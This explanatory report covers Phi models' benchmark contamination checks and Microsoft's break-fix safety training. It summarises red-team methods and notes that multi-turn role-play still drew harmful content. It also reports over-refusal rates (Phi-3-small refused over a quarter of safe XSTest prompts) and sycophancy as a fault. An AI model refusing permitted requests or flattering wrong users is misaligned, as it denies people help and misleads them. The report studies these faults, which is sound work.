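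Each writer saw three GSM8K problems as a guide to style and difficulty. In one of the new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the solver must find the selling price per share. Other people solved the new problems independently, and the team discarded any whose answers disagreed. The team also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

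GSM1k seems to match GSM8K well. People trying to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. A model that scores clearly lower on GSM1k has probably adapted to something specific to GSM8K.

The team tested every model with two prompts. The standard prompt used worked examples from GSM8K's training set, while the alternative used examples from elsewhere and a different answer format. The table gives scores in per cent for the standard prompt and gaps in percentage points for both prompts. The labels 4K and 128K show roughly how many tokens a version can handle at once.

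| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini 4K | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini 128K | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium 4K | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium 128K | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |

Eleven of the 12 gaps are positive, and Zhang and colleagues named Phi as one of the model families that systematically did better on GSM8K. The individual figures are less reliable. When the prompt changed, the gap for Phi-3-medium 128K disappeared and the two versions of Phi-3-mini switched order. Only Phi-1.5 had a steady gap of about five points. GPT-4o's gap was 0.2 with the standard prompt and −1.2 with the alternative.

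Even so, the models could solve new problems. Phi-2 got half of GSM1k right, not far behind the 54.4% scored by Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times larger. Phi-3-mini 4K scored 74.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 75.0%, which supports Microsoft's comparison of the two models on this kind of mathematics. Phi-1.5 solved more than a quarter of the new problems, too many to be explained mainly by memorised answers.

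A gap doesn't establish that GSM8K questions were in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions, assuming that a model assigns higher probability to text it has seen. Models with larger gaps tended to assign the questions higher probability, which suggests some memorisation, but the correlation was modest. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned them a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K examples, had almost no gap.

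Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers might also create a gap by collecting data similar to a benchmark or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the data were clean either, because a strong model may have seen the old questions and still be able to solve the new ones. GSM1k also can't detect broad practice with school word problems, because that would raise scores on both the old and new questions.

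### Phi-4's filter and the 2024 mathematics contests

Phi-4 came too late for the GSM1k study, but Abdin and colleagues responded to the general concern about contamination. They wrote that they had improved decontamination compared with earlier Phi models, and published the procedure. They had good reason to be careful, because they had gathered tens of millions of problems and solutions and knew that variants of some test questions were on public sites such as Hugging Face.

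The filter compared the training text with 20 benchmarks, including MATH, GPQA, HumanEval and MMLU. It first rejected any text that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, ignoring common phrases such as the standard wording of multiple-choice options. It then counted the shared runs of seven words and divided that count by the number of seven-word runs in the shorter of the two texts. It marked text with a high ratio as contaminated and text with a moderate ratio as partly contaminated.

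In one example, the filter caught a training problem because it shares a long stretch of wording with a test question, including 15 runs of seven words. In both, the average weight of the oarsmen in a boat rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces a crew member who weighs 53 kg. In the test question, there are ten oarsmen and the unknown is the new man's weight, which is 53 + 10 × 1.8 = 71 kg. In the training problem, the new man weighs 71 kg and the unknown is the number of oarsmen.

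The filter would probably have missed the same problem reworded to be about rowers who swap one teammate for a heavier one. Abdin and colleagues conceded that such methods don't work against rephrasing, which "leaves some uncertainty about the true extent of generalization". This weakness matters more for Phi-4 than for most models because rewriting was central to how the team made its training data. If a test question got past the filter and was used as a seed, the teacher model could have turned it into several versions that shared no long runs of words with the original.

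The team's strongest evidence came from the AMC-10 and AMC-12 of November 2024, school mathematics contests that were too recent to be in its training data. They are the first stage toward the Mathematical Olympiad in the United States. The four tests had 25 questions each, with 78 different questions in total. A correct answer earns six points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer none, so the maximum score is 150 and a blank test scores 37.5.

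Phi-4 averaged 91.8, against 89.8 for Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, according to Maginative's *Phi-4*. Phi-4's score equals about 15 correct answers out of 25, with none left blank. QwQ, an Alibaba model that writes out long chains of reasoning, scored 124.5, but it had more than twice as many parameters as Phi-4 and used four times as many tokens.

Abdin and colleagues disclosed that they had run three final candidate models on the contests, so they may have picked the one that scored highest by luck. They wrote that they chose the released model for other reasons, after seeing the other two scores but before measuring its own. All three scored above 89, so the choice can't have changed the general result much. The lead over Gemini deserves less weight because it was only two points.

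The contest results make it very unlikely that Phi-4's mathematical ability comes from leaked questions, whether copied or reworded. Its training targeted competition mathematics, among other things, and the results don't show how much of the ability depends on that practice. They also don't show whether leakage raised its scores on other benchmarks.

The private PhiBench test doesn't fully resolve the issue either, because the team used it to choose data mixtures and training settings. Phi-4's score may therefore be somewhat inflated, even though the questions were new.

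Maini's point about OPT suggests that a fairer comparison would be to train every model on the same practice material and then test them all on new questions. Outsiders could only approximate this for Phi-4, because they don't know exactly what Microsoft trained it on.

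## How Phi-3 was trained to be safer

Microsoft released Phi-2 without training it to refuse harmful requests, and in a later test it refused only three out of 200. Phi-3 was an assistant for the general public, so it needed that training. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) calls the method a "break-fix" cycle. In each round, one team trained the model, another tried to make it produce harmful text, and the first team used the results to train it again.

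### One round of the cycle

Each round had five steps:

1. Curate safety data. The model team started with public collections of harmful requests and answers, and had GPT-4 write new answers to some of them. It added its own examples to address faults that testers had reported.
2. Train. The team mixed the safety data with ordinary examples in both fine-tuning and DPO.
3. Evaluate. Benchmarks measured both safety and general quality, since safety training can make ordinary answers worse. The team often compared several data mixtures before choosing a version to send to the testers.
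4. Red-team. Testers tried to make that version produce harmful content.
5. Identify weaknesses. The team used the benchmark scores and the testers' findings to decide what data to make for the next round.

Suppose the testers got the model to write a convincing phishing email. The team could then collect similar requests and make DPO pairs with a refusal as the preferred answer and the phishing email as the rejected one. After more training, the testers would try the new version.

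Three groups contributed to the work. The GenAI Model Team made the data and trained the models, and the AI Red Team attacked the models. The third group, the Office of Responsible AI, works with the red team to define categories of harm under a company-wide standard, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Haider and colleagues credit 12 people from the model team, 17 from the red team and two from the Office.

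The red team worked independently of the people doing the safety training, who might have tested only the requests they knew they had covered. It chose its categories of harm from the company standard, and these didn't always match those in the training data. It was also responsible only for finding problems, so it had less reason to overlook one that would be hard to fix.

*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in organisations, found that testing often came after development was mostly complete. Fixing faults was expensive by then, which put unspoken limits on what testers could challenge. The Phi-3 testers saw the models while the training data could still change, but they too worked for Microsoft, so their independence is no substitute for an outside check.

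The red team imitated two kinds of user. A "low-skilled adversary" asks for harmful content, while an "intermediate adversary" also tries well-known tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Neither represents an expert attacker with plenty of time. The team tried both approaches in single requests and in longer conversations. They automated much of the work with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing tool, and checked its scoring by hand.

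### The 75% reduction

To measure the overall effect, Haider and colleagues ran a set of the red team's prompts on the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of the cycle. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average. Ordinary users would see harmful responses less often than in these tests, because the red team had written the prompts to provoke them.

The 75% figure probably overstates how much safer the models became in general. This is an inference from the method; the published results don't test it directly. The prompts came from the red team, whose findings also shaped the training data. A large fall shows that the team fixed many of the problems its testers had found, but it doesn't measure performance on kinds of request that nobody had thought to try. A better test would have kept some kinds of request out of the whole cycle and used them only at the end.

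The comparison also can't show how much the repetition helped, because it was between models with no safety training and models with several rounds of it. Haider and colleagues wrote that the cycle reduced many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can. That is plausible, but testing it would have required comparing one round with several.

The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives results from two public safety tests of Phi-3.5-Vision, which handles images as well as text. Safety training raised the model's score on VLGuard from 4.66 to 9.10 out of 10, but its score on RTVLM rose only from 3.56 to 5.44. The team had designed some of the training data to cover harm categories from public benchmarks, so these tests weren't entirely independent of the training either.

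### Refusing safe requests

A model that refused anything that sounds dangerous would avoid most harmful answers but be much less useful. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer. The table converts the published rates into numbers of prompts.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
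| Phi-2 | 3 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 193 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 | 31 |
| Gemma 7B | 191 | 54 |
| Llama-3 8B | 163 | 6 |

Phi-3-small refused nearly all the unsafe prompts, but also more than a quarter of the safe ones. Haider and colleagues described this as a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and observed it in every model they tested. Llama-3 shows that the trade-off can be much smaller. It refused more unsafe prompts than either Phi-3-mini or Phi-3-medium, yet wrongly refused only six safe ones. Haider and colleagues wrote that it "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates the difference, because Phi-3-medium refused five times as many safe prompts.

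XSTest uses safe prompts designed to resemble unsafe ones, so most users would see unnecessary refusals far less often than in these results. Someone asking about crime, medicine or history might still see them often.

### Longer conversations

Microsoft also had GPT-4 play a hostile user in simulated conversations and then rate the model's answers for harm from 0 to 7. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as defects. In the tests for protected content, such as copyrighted text, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around safety training, any rating above 0 counted as a defect. In the other two tests, only a rating of 3 or more did.

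| Test | Phi-2 | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Gemma 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving out protected content | 24.0 | 24.0 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| Continuing harmful text | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Summarising harmful text | 14.4 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 15.0 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 13.0 |

A fifth test measured how far answers strayed from the information in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 4 where lower is better. Phi-2 scored 1.48, and the Phi-3 models scored between 0.21 and 0.60.

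Haider and colleagues fairly described the Phi-3 results as better than or comparable to those of the other models, but the improvement over Phi-2 was uneven. Phi-3 continued harmful text much less often, but it was no better at withholding protected content, and its jailbreak rate was only about a fifth to a quarter lower. These differences suggest that the benefit of safety training depends heavily on what is measured, which is another reason not to treat 75% as a general figure. Phi-2 is a different model, though, so this isn't a before-and-after test of the training.

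Model size also complicates the comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions better, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to jailbreak. A smaller model may resist an elaborate attack only because it can't follow the attack's instructions.

### Recognising harm and avoiding it

DecodingTrust, one of the public benchmarks in the safety report, covers stereotypes, privacy, fairness and other risks, but its scores mostly reflect how well a model understands those risks. Its stereotype test, for example, checks whether the model can identify a stereotype in a prompt. ToxiGen, another public benchmark in the report, uses 274,000 machine-generated prompts to test whether a model can detect hate speech, including hate speech with no obvious slurs. Neither benchmark measures whether the model would write something harmful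 if asked.

Gemma had the lowest ToxiGen score of the six models tested, at 0.572, yet refused 191 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts. Mistral 7B scored higher, at 0.677, but refused only eight. The Phi-3 models scored from 0.764 to 0.855, against 0.589 for Phi-2, so they were clearly better at recognising hateful text. This would help a developer who wanted to use one as a filter.

No model scored best in every category of the DecodingTrust benchmark. Phi-3-small scored higher than Phi-2 on privacy (0.993 versus 0.568) but lower on fairness (0.589 versus 0.668).

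### Phi-3.5 in other languages

An August 2024 update to the report added tests of Phi-3.5, which Microsoft had designed to handle more languages. Fluent speakers on the red team tested it in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found similar behaviour in all four. This surprised Bullwinkel and colleagues because the post-training had been only in English. They cautioned that the pattern might not hold for languages with less training data, and that what counts as harmful varies between cultures. The testers found that the model could still produce harmful content during role-play over several turns.

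The automated tests showed larger differences between languages. One test, XSafety, has about 2,800 malicious prompts in each language. Phi-3.5-mini refused 88% of them in German, 87% in French and 86% in Spanish, but only 69% in Chinese and 60% in Japanese. Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, had much the same pattern, so the prompts or the way GPT-4 judged the answers may partly explain the differences. An answer that isn't a refusal may also be harmless. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about the red team's finding for Chinese.

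Phi-3.5-mini rarely continued harmful text in any of the seven non-English languages tested. Its defect rate ranged from 0.7% in German to 1.6% in Spanish, compared with 0.6% in English. Mistral-Nemo's rates in the same seven languages were between 2.3% and 3.4%.

### Grades from outside Microsoft

The best independent evidence comes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the nonprofit MLCommons launched on 4 December 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official test prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). The prompts cover 12 kinds of harm and imitate users with little or moderate knowledge of how to get around safety training.

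In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Phi-3.5-MoE received "Very Good" and Phi-3.5-mini received "Good", the same grade as GPT-4o. Phi-3.5-mini also received "Good" when MLCommons tested it in French without outside filters.

MLCommons sets these grades by comparing each system with the second-best openly available model with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A "Good" means the system gave 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as that model, and a "Very Good" means it gave less than half as many. The results suggest that Microsoft's safety training worked on prompts its own staff hadn't written, at least compared with other models of the time. But AILuminate tests only single requests, so it can't detect the weakness in long role-play conversations.

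### Phi-4

Microsoft used much the same approach for Phi-4. Abdin and colleagues included safety examples in both rounds of DPO, grouped with examples that trained the model to acknowledge when it couldn't answer a question. The two kinds of examples together made up about 1% of the data in the first round and 5% in the second.

The red team tested Phi-4 for two weeks and found that it behaved much like the Phi-3 models. The team also identified several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more safety training. The model resisted a wide range of attacks, including some that the testers had generated automatically against Phi-3-medium.

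Phi-4's results on Microsoft's simulated conversations were mixed. Its jailbreak defect rate was 7.3%, compared with 10.7% to 11.7% for the Phi-3 models in the same table. It gave out protected content about half as often as they did. But it continued harmful text in 3.6% of cases, the highest rate of the eight models in the table, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% for Phi-3.

The comparison may not be entirely fair. Abdin and colleagues wrote in the Phi-4 report that GPT-4o simulated the conversations and rated the answers, whereas GPT-4 had done both for the Phi-3 report. The defect rates for Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium are identical in the two reports, so the team probably reused the old scores instead of retesting those models with GPT-4o.

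Scores on this benchmark can also vary for the same model. Phi-3.5-MoE's rate for protected content is 10.5% in the *Phi-3 Technical Report* and 15.2% in the safety report. The increase in harmful continuations was large enough, relative to the old rates, to deserve an explanation, but the results as a whole don't show that Phi-4 was either safer or less safe than Phi-3.

### After release

Microsoft continued to red-team the series, and DIGIT reported that the company's red team carried out 67 operations in 2024, covering every new Phi release. When Microsoft hosts a model, it can also filter the inputs and outputs. It has much less control over a downloadable model, because developers can change it and run it without filters.

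Haider and colleagues therefore left much of the responsibility to developers. They advised developers to consider filters and further fine-tuning, and to test each model in its intended setting. They also warned against using the models in decisions about credit, jobs or housing without further assessment, and recommended extra safeguards for legal and health advice. For Phi-3.5, they suggested limiting the length of conversations, since answers could become repetitive or inconsistent in very long chats.

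Further training can weaken the effects of a model's safety training even when the model remains just as useful, so Microsoft recommends that teams adapting a model test its safety as well as its ability.

Haider and colleagues argued that releasing Phi-3 added no meaningful risk, because larger models and other sources of information were already available. This may well have been true in 2024, but the argument doesn't depend on whether the safety training worked.

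### Automating the repairs

The break-fix cycle took a lot of human work. A3, a system from Anthropic's fellowship programme, automates much of a similar loop (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026). It starts with a single example of bad behaviour and proposes other kinds of request that might cause the same fault. For each kind, it writes harmful requests and harmless counterparts. It then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the training mixture based on the results.

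A3 addresses two weaknesses in the evidence for Phi-3. It excludes some kinds of request from training and uses them only for testing. When choosing the training mixture, it also counts how often the model responds badly to harmless requests, so a version that refuses too much is less likely to be chosen.

The researchers tried A3 mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B, a model the size of Phi-3-small. One of the faults they tried to repair was sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. On the held-out kinds of request, the repaired model failed 5.3% of the time and overcorrected on 1.1% of harmless requests. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The tests aren't directly comparable, but the second result is much less impressive. Held-out requests can still make a repair look better than it is when the same system writes both the training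 and test data.

A3 also needs a person or another tool to find the first example of a fault, so it replaces more of the model team's work than the red team's. It was less effective on Llama-3.1-8B, which easily lost general abilities during the extra training. To prevent this, 85% of the training mixture had to be ordinary data, which left little room for data to fix the fault. The researchers recommended mixing safety data into a model's general post-training from the start, as Microsoft had done with Phi-3.
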